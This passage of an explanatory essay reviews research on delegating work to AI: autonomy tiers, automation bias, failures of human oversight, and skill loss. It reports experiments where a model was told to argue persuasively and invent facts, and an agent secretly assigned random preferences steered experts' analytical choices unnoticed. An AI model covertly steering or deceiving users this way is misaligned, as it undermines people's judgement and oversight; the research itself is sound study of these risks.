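Many teams don't know their error rates, catch rates or losses well enough to do these sums. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, short for Human–AI Integration Framework, offers a rule that needs only rough ratings. A team rates each task on how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the output, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done on that type of task before. A matrix then gives a default level of autonomy:

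| Task definition, verifiability, AI's record | Minor consequences | Medium consequences | Serious consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High, high, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High, medium, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
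| Low definition or low verifiability | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| No record yet | Tier 1, as a pilot | Tier 1, as a pilot | No AI |

In Tier 1 a person does the work with some help from the AI. In Tier 2 the AI produces the output and a person reviews all of it before it goes out. In Tier 3 people check a sample afterwards, starting at 20%. In Tier 4 the AI works alone within set limits, with periodic audits. Every output has a named human owner in all four tiers.

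The matrix often gives the same answer as the cost model. If the customs declarations count as well defined, moderately easy to verify and backed by an established record, the team would check only a sample when errors are minor and review everything when they are moderately serious. The two methods give different answers when errors are very expensive. If an uncaught error cost £10,000, checked delegation would cost about £260 per declaration and working by hand £560. Checked delegation would therefore still be cheaper under the cost model, but Bara's matrix would return the work to the clerk.

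They also differ on whether one criterion can make up for another. In the cost model, a proof checker makes an AI usable from the first day, while Bara would start any untested AI in Tier 1. Bara would also keep an AI that picks music for a waiting room in Tier 1, however well it had done, because its output is a matter of taste and hard to verify, even though it could safely work alone. Bara's caution makes more sense where the numbers are guesses. If a team thinks its reviewers catch 80% of errors when they really catch 20%, a check that barely helps will look worthwhile in the cost model. Bara suggests that experienced teams plant known errors to find out what their reviewers catch.

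Bara also recommends increasing autonomy gradually, with at least three work cycles before a task moves from Tier 1 to Tier 2, five more before Tier 3 and eight more before Tier 4. Any team member can move a task back down without formal approval, and one critical error is enough to move it down immediately. This asymmetry is sensible because a single failure can reveal more than a run of successes. But counting cycles is a weak test if each contains few tasks. If a team completes eight cycles of ten tasks without an error, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 4%.

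Nobody had tested HAIF in the field when Bara published it, and he describes its thresholds as estimates. The matrix also leaves out many combinations, so teams have to use judgement. In his invented example, a team puts a documentation update in Tier 2, although the closest row of the matrix gives Tier 1. The update then needs significant revision, and the team moves such work down to Tier 1.

### What people want to delegate

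People's preferences follow neither method closely. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) asked people in the United States about 100 tasks, from diagnosing cancer to cleaning the house, and collected 992 usable responses. Participants chose among doing the task without AI, leading with AI's help, letting the AI lead with a person's help, and full automation. On average, they did not prefer full automation for any task, and they most often wanted a person to lead.

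In Lubars and Tan's study, trust in the AI's ability had the strongest correlation with willingness to delegate, at 0.52 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined an expert doing it. Ratings of risk, including the harm a failure would do, had no statistically significant correlation with willingness to delegate after correction for the number of tests.

A newer survey found more interest in automation. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of certain everyday tasks they would want it to do. Each person rated nine of the 45 tasks. People wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. They were most willing to delegate travel and communication, and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support. The two surveys used different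 questions, tasks and samples, so the difference in their results doesn't show how much attitudes changed.

Trust was again the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. People also wanted more automation if they expected to save money or had already used AI for the task. After accounting for trust and other factors, Wheeler and colleagues detected no effect from how much a task affected the well-being of people the participants cared about. People may consider the stakes when they decide how far to trust an AI, but that wouldn't explain why Lubars and Tan found only weak correlations with risk before any such adjustment.

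Neither survey included a question about how easily people could check the result, so the surveys can't show whether verifiability affects what people want to delegate. Some participants in the newer survey wanted to keep control. One wanted the AI to adjust a health plan "autonomously" but added, "I want to approve and review major changes". However, only 9% of the written answers included an explicit request for review, approval or the final say. People who trust an AI more than its record justifies may therefore delegate too much without asking for a check.

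The surveys also point to a benefit of doing a task oneself, which the cost model leaves out. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less automation. Lubars and Tan's participants were much less willing to delegate reading a bedtime story to their child than scheduling an important business meeting, although they rated the scheduling as riskier. For a parent who enjoys reading the story, doing it themselves has a negative cost, so even a free AI that never makes a mistake would be a worse choice.

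## Why people fail to catch the machine's errors

A reviewer's catch rate depends on how carefully the reviewer looks, and people who work with a machine that is usually right often stop looking carefully. This makes a firm's estimate of the catch rate less reliable than it is in the cost model. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice or its silence instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine didn't flag.

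In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice although other available information contradicts it. Suppose a pharmacist uses software that suggests doses and warns of dangerous drug combinations. The pharmacist makes an omission error if the software gives no warning because it has no data on a new drug, and the pharmacist dispenses a dangerous combination without looking it up. It is a commission error to dispense an adult's dose that the software suggested for a child when the child's age is on the prescription.

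A commission error can happen in three ways. The pharmacist may not look at the age, may see it but decide the software is more likely to be right, or may read it without taking it in. A rule that pharmacists must open the full prescription would help only in the first case.

Automation bias overlaps with complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, and that experts show it as well as beginners. Automation bias shows up in people's decisions, whereas a pharmacist's complacency causes no errors as long as the software is right.

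Anchoring is the tendency for the first number or judgement a person sees to influence their own, whether or not it comes from a machine. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* gives the example of a teacher who sees the score "AI content: 87%" before assessing an essay. The score may affect how the teacher reads the essay, as a colleague's remark might.

Following a machine without checking is not always a mistake, because its errors may be too rare to justify looking up every dose. Ignoring a child's age is harder to excuse, because reading it takes only a second.

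### Evidence from a simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on both errors, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes it in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

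The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on the other six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

The students estimated that the aid was about 82% reliable, when it was 94% reliable, so an inflated opinion of it can't explain why they missed its errors. People can fail to look for a machine's mistakes even when they know it makes them.

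Over all 100 events, the students with the aid gave more correct responses than those without it, 88.7 against 83.7. The abstract of the 1999 article presents the students without the aid as the better performers, which is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the events where it failed. They would have been better off without it if a mistake on the second kind of event did twice as much harm as a mistake on the first. The same would be true if the aid had failed on more than about one event in five, assuming the students behaved in the same way.

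Professionals also miss the machine's errors. In 2012 Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of software that advises clinicians, and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a more recent experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience therefore made radiologists much better at catching wrong suggestions, but even the very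 experienced ones misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with one.

### Why reliable machines are harder to supervise

Reviewers see fewer mistakes as a machine improves. Someone who reads 50 outputs a day will encounter about five errors a day if the machine is wrong one time in ten, but only about one every four working weeks if it is wrong one time in 1,000. In the second case, careful reading has no visible result on most days.

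*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system can do by itself, the less practised and informed its operator is when they have to step in. The degree of automation matters as well as its reliability. Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014 and found that more automation tended to improve routine performance but worsen people's performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

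A more reliable AI can still be safer when its reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors, because there are fewer errors to catch. The danger is that it may suddenly get worse. Suppose its reviewers have come to catch only 40% of its errors, and a faulty update raises its error rate to 30%. Then 18% of cases will contain an uncaught error, compared with 6% if reviewers still caught 80% of errors.

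Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice such a breakdown. They had 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy in earlier validation as 96%. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the sound also didn't match its picture on the screen.

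The participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. There were only two possible answers, and the AI was wrong on all of the last ten recordings, so participants must have followed it 42% of the time. Half of the participants classified each sound on their own before seeing the advice. Their unaided accuracy stayed roughly constant, and after the first ten recordings it was higher than the accuracy participants achieved with the AI's help. Yet only six of the 48 reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

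Participants who classified first could in principle have detected a less accurate AI by counting how often they disagreed with it. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time alone, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She will disagree with a 90% accurate AI on about three recordings in ten, with a 60% accurate AI on four or five, and with an AI that is always wrong on seven or eight. But a disagreement doesn't show who is mistaken, and a doctor who believes that the AI is 96% accurate has reason to think the mistake is hers. The participants' ratings fit this explanation, since their confidence in their own classifications fell faster than their trust in the AI, although their unaided accuracy had not declined. Schlicker and colleagues consider this explanation tentative.

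Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect malfunctions than doctors treating patients under time pressure, because they can monitor shifts across many cases. For one doctor, four disagreements instead of three could easily be chance. Across a hospital's 480 patients, a rise from 144 disagreements to 216 almost certainly means that something has changed, even if the cause is still unknown.

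The trial has limits. The AI got worse unusually fast, the participants had none of the other information a doctor would have about a patient, and the last ten recordings combined two faults, so it isn't clear which one affected the results. In a clinic, a doctor might have more clues to a malfunction but also more distractions.

### Learning that an adviser is wrong

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if somebody tells them the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave students questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. Every student then discussed five of the questions with the AI model GPT-4.5. The researchers had the model argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and always against the student's own answer in the fifth.

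In one experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. A model that had been right in the first four conversations persuaded the student in the fifth 95% of the time, and a model that had been wrong in all four still did so 61% of the time. In a second experiment, 128 students received no feedback. Because they didn't know the model's record, it made no difference, and the rates were 90% and 89%.

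Students in those experiments had felt unsure about the fifth question, so it didn't take much to change their minds. A third experiment, with 420 students, used a question that each student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. With feedback, 67% of students who used the reliable model gave up the right answer, compared with 21% of those who used the unreliable one, which was consistently wrong. Without feedback, the rates were 38% for the reliable model and 48% for the unreliable one, a difference that could be due to chance.

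The students relied heavily on the model from the first conversation and relied on it less only when they learned of mistakes. Even without feedback, students in the second experiment rated the unreliable model as wrong somewhat more often than the reliable one, but they followed both equally.

These rates are probably higher than an ordinary assistant would achieve, because the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as it could and let it make up facts. The result about feedback is more important for delegation, because people mostly ask an AI about things they don't know, and they may not learn the answer to a question about a career or an investment for years.

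Feedback that a person has to interpret may not be enough to reveal an AI's errors. DHInsights reports two experiments in which doctors treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted by how well they would respond to a drug. The doctors saw each patient's outcome, which gave them enough information to discover that the sorting was wrong. In the second experiment, patients recovered just as often without the drug, but the doctors didn't notice that it had no effect. They were no better at spotting the AI's errors than laypeople in an earlier study. When a patient takes a drug and gets better, the AI appears to have been right, even if the patient would have recovered anyway.

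### Giving up "I don't know"

A person who is unsure can also decline to answer, which at work often means passing the case to someone who knows more. Access to an AI seems to make people much less willing to do this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and were chosen because the AI model almost always got them wrong. Participants could always leave an answer blank or write that they didn't know.

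In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The drop was just as large when the AI's answer appeared automatically. Among people who weren't paid for accuracy, those with the AI got 9% of the questions right, compared with 28% for those without it, so the AI's answers must have replaced correct answers that people would have given on their own. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants with access to the AI rated their confidence at an average of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without it.

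Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain this, since the tool was wrong. But the participants had little way of knowing that. In some of the experiments, a right answer earned ten cents, a wrong answer lost ten cents and a blank cost nothing, so it made sense for participants to answer whenever they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. Paid participants with AI access had an average confidence of 74 where the researchers measured it. Their mistake was being too confident, since anyone that confident had good reason to answer.

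When researchers in one experiment repeated the payment rule before every question, paid participants who could consult the AI got 16% of questions right, declined to answer 8% and got the rest wrong. They lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, while people without the AI lost about three cents.

Nobody has tested whether people stop admitting ignorance to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If they do, the harm would be smaller because more of their answers would be correct. But the cases that most need an expert would still be less likely to reach one.

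### Rejecting good advice

People also overrule machines that are right. On the first ten recordings in the heart-sound trial, the AI was 90% accurate, but participants using it were 81% accurate. They would have matched the AI by accepting every recommendation, so they must have rejected correct advice on at least 9% of the recordings, and on about 19% if they also caught all of the AI's mistakes.

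Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency "algorithm aversion" in two papers. They found that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, but will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust it even slightly. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and its user 80%. If the user sees one bad recommendation and works alone from then on, their error rate doubles.

Aversion and automation bias can both occur in the same person, because they depend on what the person sees. Someone may lose trust in a good system after an obvious mistake but keep trusting a bad one whose mistakes stay hidden. People also undervalue advice from others. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that they usually move only about a third of the way towards it, when they would do better to average it with their own opinion.

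Simply making reviewers more suspicious is a poor remedy because, although they may catch more errors, they will also reject more correct answers. For example, if an AI is right in 95 cases out of 100, and a warning leads reviewers to catch two more of its five errors but also to replace four correct answers with wrong ones, the warning does more harm than good unless the errors they caught were much more serious.

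### What helps reviewers

A popular remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice, so that the advice can't anchor them. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar ways of making people stop and think reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's advice did, although participants disliked the designs that worked best. In the heart-sound trial, however, deciding first brought no overall benefit. On the last ten recordings, participants who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, that difference may not hold up in a larger trial.

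The results may differ because the tasks were different. Deciding first gives a person two answers to compare, but they still need some way to tell which is right, and replaying the same heart sound may not have provided one. Deciding first also uses up most of the time the AI was supposed to save. In the customs example, each check would take £60 of a colleague's time instead of £15 if they had to prepare the declaration before seeing the AI's version.

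Explanations do not reliably help people catch an AI's errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors, who used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. Polished explanations made wrong diagnoses persuasive, though much less so to people with clinical training. In another study, explanations did not significantly reduce the harm a biased AI did to clinicians' accuracy, according to a doctor quoted in MDedge. Jones and colleagues tested whether students were more persuaded by a conversation with an AI or by a hint that named an answer without giving reasons. In their third experiment, where the AI's final answer was always wrong, conversations persuaded 42% of students, while hints persuaded only 17%.

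An explanation is more useful if it makes the answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the mazes were hard, because following a marked route takes much less effort than solving the maze. They made little difference when the mazes were easy and people could check the AI's answer without help. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more by being right.

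Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that this is why explanations so often fail to help. Most describe what influenced the AI's answer, which doesn't let anyone verify it. If an AI tells a manager that a contract's length and wording suggest a high risk, the manager can do little to check that. If the AI instead says that clause 14 lets the supplier raise prices without notice, the manager can read the clause in a minute. The second explanation works like a certificate for that one claim. It doesn't help with omission errors, though, because the AI can't point to a clause that it has overlooked.

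Paying for accuracy helps somewhat. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants with access to the AI got more answers right when money was at stake. When the advice appeared automatically, for example, they got 14% right instead of 7%. When they could choose whether to consult the AI, they consulted it less often if they were paid for accuracy. When the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question, people with the AI also declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2%. But people without it declined 41% of the time under the same rule, so payment closed only a small part of the gap. Larger rewards might have closed more of it.

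According to *Check the box!*, a paper on automation bias in hiring, making people accountable for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias in a flight simulation. But if an organisation punishes reviewers for each error they let through and not for the good work they reject, they can protect themselves by rejecting almost everything.

In a follow-up experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the aid didn't announce and to follow its wrong instructions. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their lapses are unrelated, together they should catch 84%. Perhaps the crews did no better than individuals because both members relied on the aid, or each relied on the other.

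In the same experiment, training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This difference makes sense because a trained person who receives an instruction can remember to compare it with the gauges, but when the aid gives no instruction, nothing reminds them to check. Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic, concluding in their review that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias.

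Bara recommends planting errors to measure how many reviewers catch. Planted errors could also provide the feedback that Jones and colleagues found so important. Suppose an AI errs once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer reads 50 a day. If the firm plants one error in every 50 cases, the reviewer will meet one a day instead of one a month, and will find out each evening whether they caught it. After four weeks the firm will have 20 results for each reviewer, enough to distinguish someone who catches nearly everything from someone who approves without reading. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray scans of real luggage.

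The case for planting errors in AI output is still mostly inferred from experiments on feedback. Planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the plants and the measured catch rate will be too high. An organisation can only plant the kinds of error it has thought of, and must make sure that none reaches a customer. But planted omissions, unlike training, give reviewers a regular reason to look where the AI has flagged nothing.

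### Laws that require a human overseer

Lawmakers often rely on human reviewers to make AI safe. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers should be able under the Act to monitor for anomalies, interpret outputs, override or reverse them, and stay alert to automation bias, among other things. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

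The Act counts recruitment software as high-risk. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical process in which an AI reads the applications, scores them and draws up a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. If 400 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 20 applications on the shortlist, they may notice a weak candidate whom the AI scored too highly, but they can't notice a strong one among the 380 it left out. Somebody has to read a sample of the rejected applications to catch those errors.

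The recruiter may also lack the information to judge the AI's scores. Punzi and colleagues explain that a company selling recruitment software often builds it on another company's general-purpose model. The seller must comply with the rules for high-risk systems but may be unable to get the technical details it needs from the model's developer, in which case the recruiter has even less information.

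Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically do what is required of them, especially when an AI agent needs one approval after another. They want developers to add pauses at important points and make an agent's state easier to follow, and employers to rotate reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue.

In a 2022 study of 41 policies on government algorithms, the legal scholar Ben Green argued that people can't provide the oversight these policies demand. Requiring it anyway may do harm, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets the agency blame the employee who approved its output. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the proposed oversight works.

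Human reviewers can still limit the damage when an AI fails completely, even if they miss many individual errors. When the heart-sound AI was wrong every time, participants still got 58% of the recordings right, while the AI alone would have scored 0%.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight. People and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. Their participants did no better than the AI alone while it was working well, and worse than people alone once it had deteriorated. An employer could test its recruiters against both standards by taking applications that a panel has already judged, planting wrong scores among the AI's, and comparing the recruiters' decisions with and without the scores.

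## What checking each answer leaves out: judgement calls and fading skill

An employer can test its recruiters this way because a panel has already decided which applications are strong. But much professional work involves choices that no panel could mark right or wrong. Two analysts can measure the same programme in different, defensible ways and reach opposite conclusions. A firm that decides what to delegate by asking how many errors a check would catch does not account for these choices. It may also overlook how years of delegation affect the skill of the people who check.

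### An agent with a preference set by coin flip

According to Anthropic's post *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. The paper behind the post, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), tested this assumption on 50 analysts who work in causal inference, the statistics of estimating how one thing affects another.

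The analysts spent about an hour with the coding agent Claude Code, evaluating an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of members had signed up, and the board had to decide whether to extend the service or end it. The board wanted a rise in productivity of about 3% to 4% but had not said what it meant by productivity, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). Each analyst therefore had to make four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists along with the final recommendation:

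| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare how enrolled farms and other farms changed over time | Compare their results directly, adjusting for known differences |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | All members |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By how much each farm produces |

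For each analyst, coin flips determined which option the agent would favour on each choice and in the recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for its side, falsify nothing, and switch sides if the data clearly supported the other option. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that none of the analysts suspected this.

On the four analytical choices, the analysts went with the agent's side 86% of the time. That side was chosen at random, so they would have matched it 50% of the time if it had no influence, and some of the agreement is chance. If a share f of choices follow the agent and the rest ignore it, the rate of agreement is f + (1 − f)/2, which equals 86% when f is 72%. By this estimate, the agent determined nearly three quarters of the choices. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst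 switched 60% of the time. More experience, more education or less trust in AI did not reliably protect people, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

Afterwards most analysts remembered their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet when they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The 15% is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone asked to justify a choice will naturally give reasons without saying where they came from. But people do misjudge what has influenced them, with or without AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers planted false prices in property listings. Experienced estate agents were swayed as much as students but largely denied it, while the students admitted it.

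The agent had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. Its preference shifted recommendations by 17 percentage points, against 72 for the analytical choices, and the 17-point shift could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the coin flips for the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This prediction was not part of the registered plan, so a second trial might well find a lower figure. The choices could plausibly have this effect because each could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. Suppose the service raised yield per hectare by 6%, but farms spent more to achieve it, so yield per unit of cost rose by only 1%. An analyst would recommend extending the service using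 the first measure and ending it using the second, without making an error in either case.

Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people decide what to build and the agent decides how. This division of labour is less safe than it sounds, because in the farm trial the choice of method did much to determine the answer.

The analysts may still have done better with the agent than they would have alone. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI, and six of their 11 analyses (55%) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. They also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. This group was small and had chosen to work without AI, so its members may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, the gap is large, and a firm that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence might get more mistakes in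 their work.

The trial probably overstates what an ordinary agent does, because the researchers told this one to take sides. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. The trial used only one task, with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Almost a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They did not compare the agent with a human colleague, who might have been just as persuasive.

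### When neither answer is wrong

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. As Herdağdelen and colleagues point out, that definition can't be applied to the farm study, because an analyst who measures yield per hectare has made no mistake, whoever suggested the measure. A review that looks only for mistakes will therefore pass the analysis. There is also no error rate for the agent or catch rate for a reviewer on this choice, so checking it has no value in the cost model.

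Researchers can measure an agent's influence by changing its preference at random and seeing how far people's choices move. This does not measure harm, because if both options are defensible, an analyst who follows the agent still produces a defensible analysis, and the analyst's own preference might have been just as arbitrary. Expert judgement is also unstable. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) found that 57 researchers' ratings of the same idea drifted over time.

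The harm is clearer when someone other than the analyst should make the choice. If the service helps small farms but not large ones, it will look successful when the analyst counts every farm equally and much less successful when the analyst weights farms by production. The cooperative's board should decide which farms the cooperative exists to help. An analyst working without the agent could also decide this without telling the board, but would at least have to think of an answer. Analysts using the agent neither took a position nor asked about alternatives on 39% of the decisions.

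The problem is also clearer when many people use the same model. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Suppose 20 cooperatives each commission a study, every analyst uses this agent, and they follow its preference 86% of the time. About 17 of the 20 studies will then use the same measure of productivity. If the analysts had chosen independently and had no preference on average, the chance of at least 17 choosing that measure would be about one in 800. Someone reading the 20 studies would reasonably conclude that experts had converged on the measure for good reasons, when most of them had followed one model's default. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of this kind of false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety. An agent that only has a default would probably influence people less than one told to argue for it. Shared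 defaults also make studies easier to compare, which is a benefit as long as readers know that the default is only a convention.

One remedy is to run the analysis with every combination of choices, which AI makes much easier. Four choices with two options each give 16 possible analyses, and an agent could run all of them in little more time than it takes to run one. If the service passes the board's threshold in 15 of the 16, the choices hardly matter, but if it passes in only eight, the board needs to know which choices change the result. Somebody still has to notice where the choices are. Turner suggests giving the agent standing instructions to state each one and explain why a competent analyst might decide otherwise. KIberblick advises people to write down which way they lean before they ask the agent. That might help, but the analysts who had already taken a side and then met disagreement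 still switched more often than not.

### The skill that checking needs

People who know a kind of work well seem to be better at supervising an AI that does it. In the analysis of Claude Code sessions, people with expertise in the subject succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use an AI agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Participants who delegated more work completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less of the test, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced. The sample is small, but if checking does take skill at the task, it matters whether people who delegate the task keep that skill.

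Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" suggests that operators may lose skill as machines do more, because they get less practice. The article was about industrial plants, where operators had to take over mainly when conditions were unusual, so the job demanded more skill than before. The first operators of an automated plant usually manage because they learned the job before the machines arrived, but their successors never ran the plant by hand. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

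A 2025 study of endoscopists suggests that experienced doctors can lose skill within months. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, which has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the researchers didn't assign patients at random, so the patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first, and the doctors' workload may also have changed.

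The study measured how well doctors find growths unaided, not how well they judge an AI's suggestions. It bears directly on omission errors, because when the AI fails to highlight a growth, the doctor has to find it unaided. If a hospital measured its doctors' catch rate before introducing the AI, that figure could therefore be too high a few months later.

Younger workers may never acquire the skill. Anthropic tested this in a randomised trial, published in 2026, with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All used the programming language Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it, and half could use an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding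 and diagnosing errors in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The AI group finished the features about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four engineers who left all the coding to it were the fastest, at about 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood scored 86%. The groups are tiny and the engineers chose their own approach, so the keener learners may simply have asked better questions. Engineers without AI ran into more errors, and Anthropic suspects that they learned by fixing them. The quiz came right after the task, so the trial doesn't show whether the gap would last, or whether the AI group would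 have caught up after a few weeks with the library.

### Are the easiest tasks to delegate the ones that teach checking?

Beginners usually start with small, routine tasks that have clear answers, which are also the first tasks to hand to an AI by the criteria of reliability, verifiability and scope. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, argues from university mathematics that delegating these tasks may be a mistake, because doing them by hand builds the understanding students need to check harder work later.

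Osano distinguishes bounded checks from unbounded ones. Suppose an AI says that the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) stretches the column (1, −1) by a factor of three. A student can multiply them, get (1, −1) again, and see that the factor is one. This check is bounded because it takes a single multiplication and no knowledge of how the AI got its answer. Osano accepts that a student who couldn't have found an answer can still confirm it when a bounded check exists, but also writes at one point that such a student can't run the check, which seems too strong.

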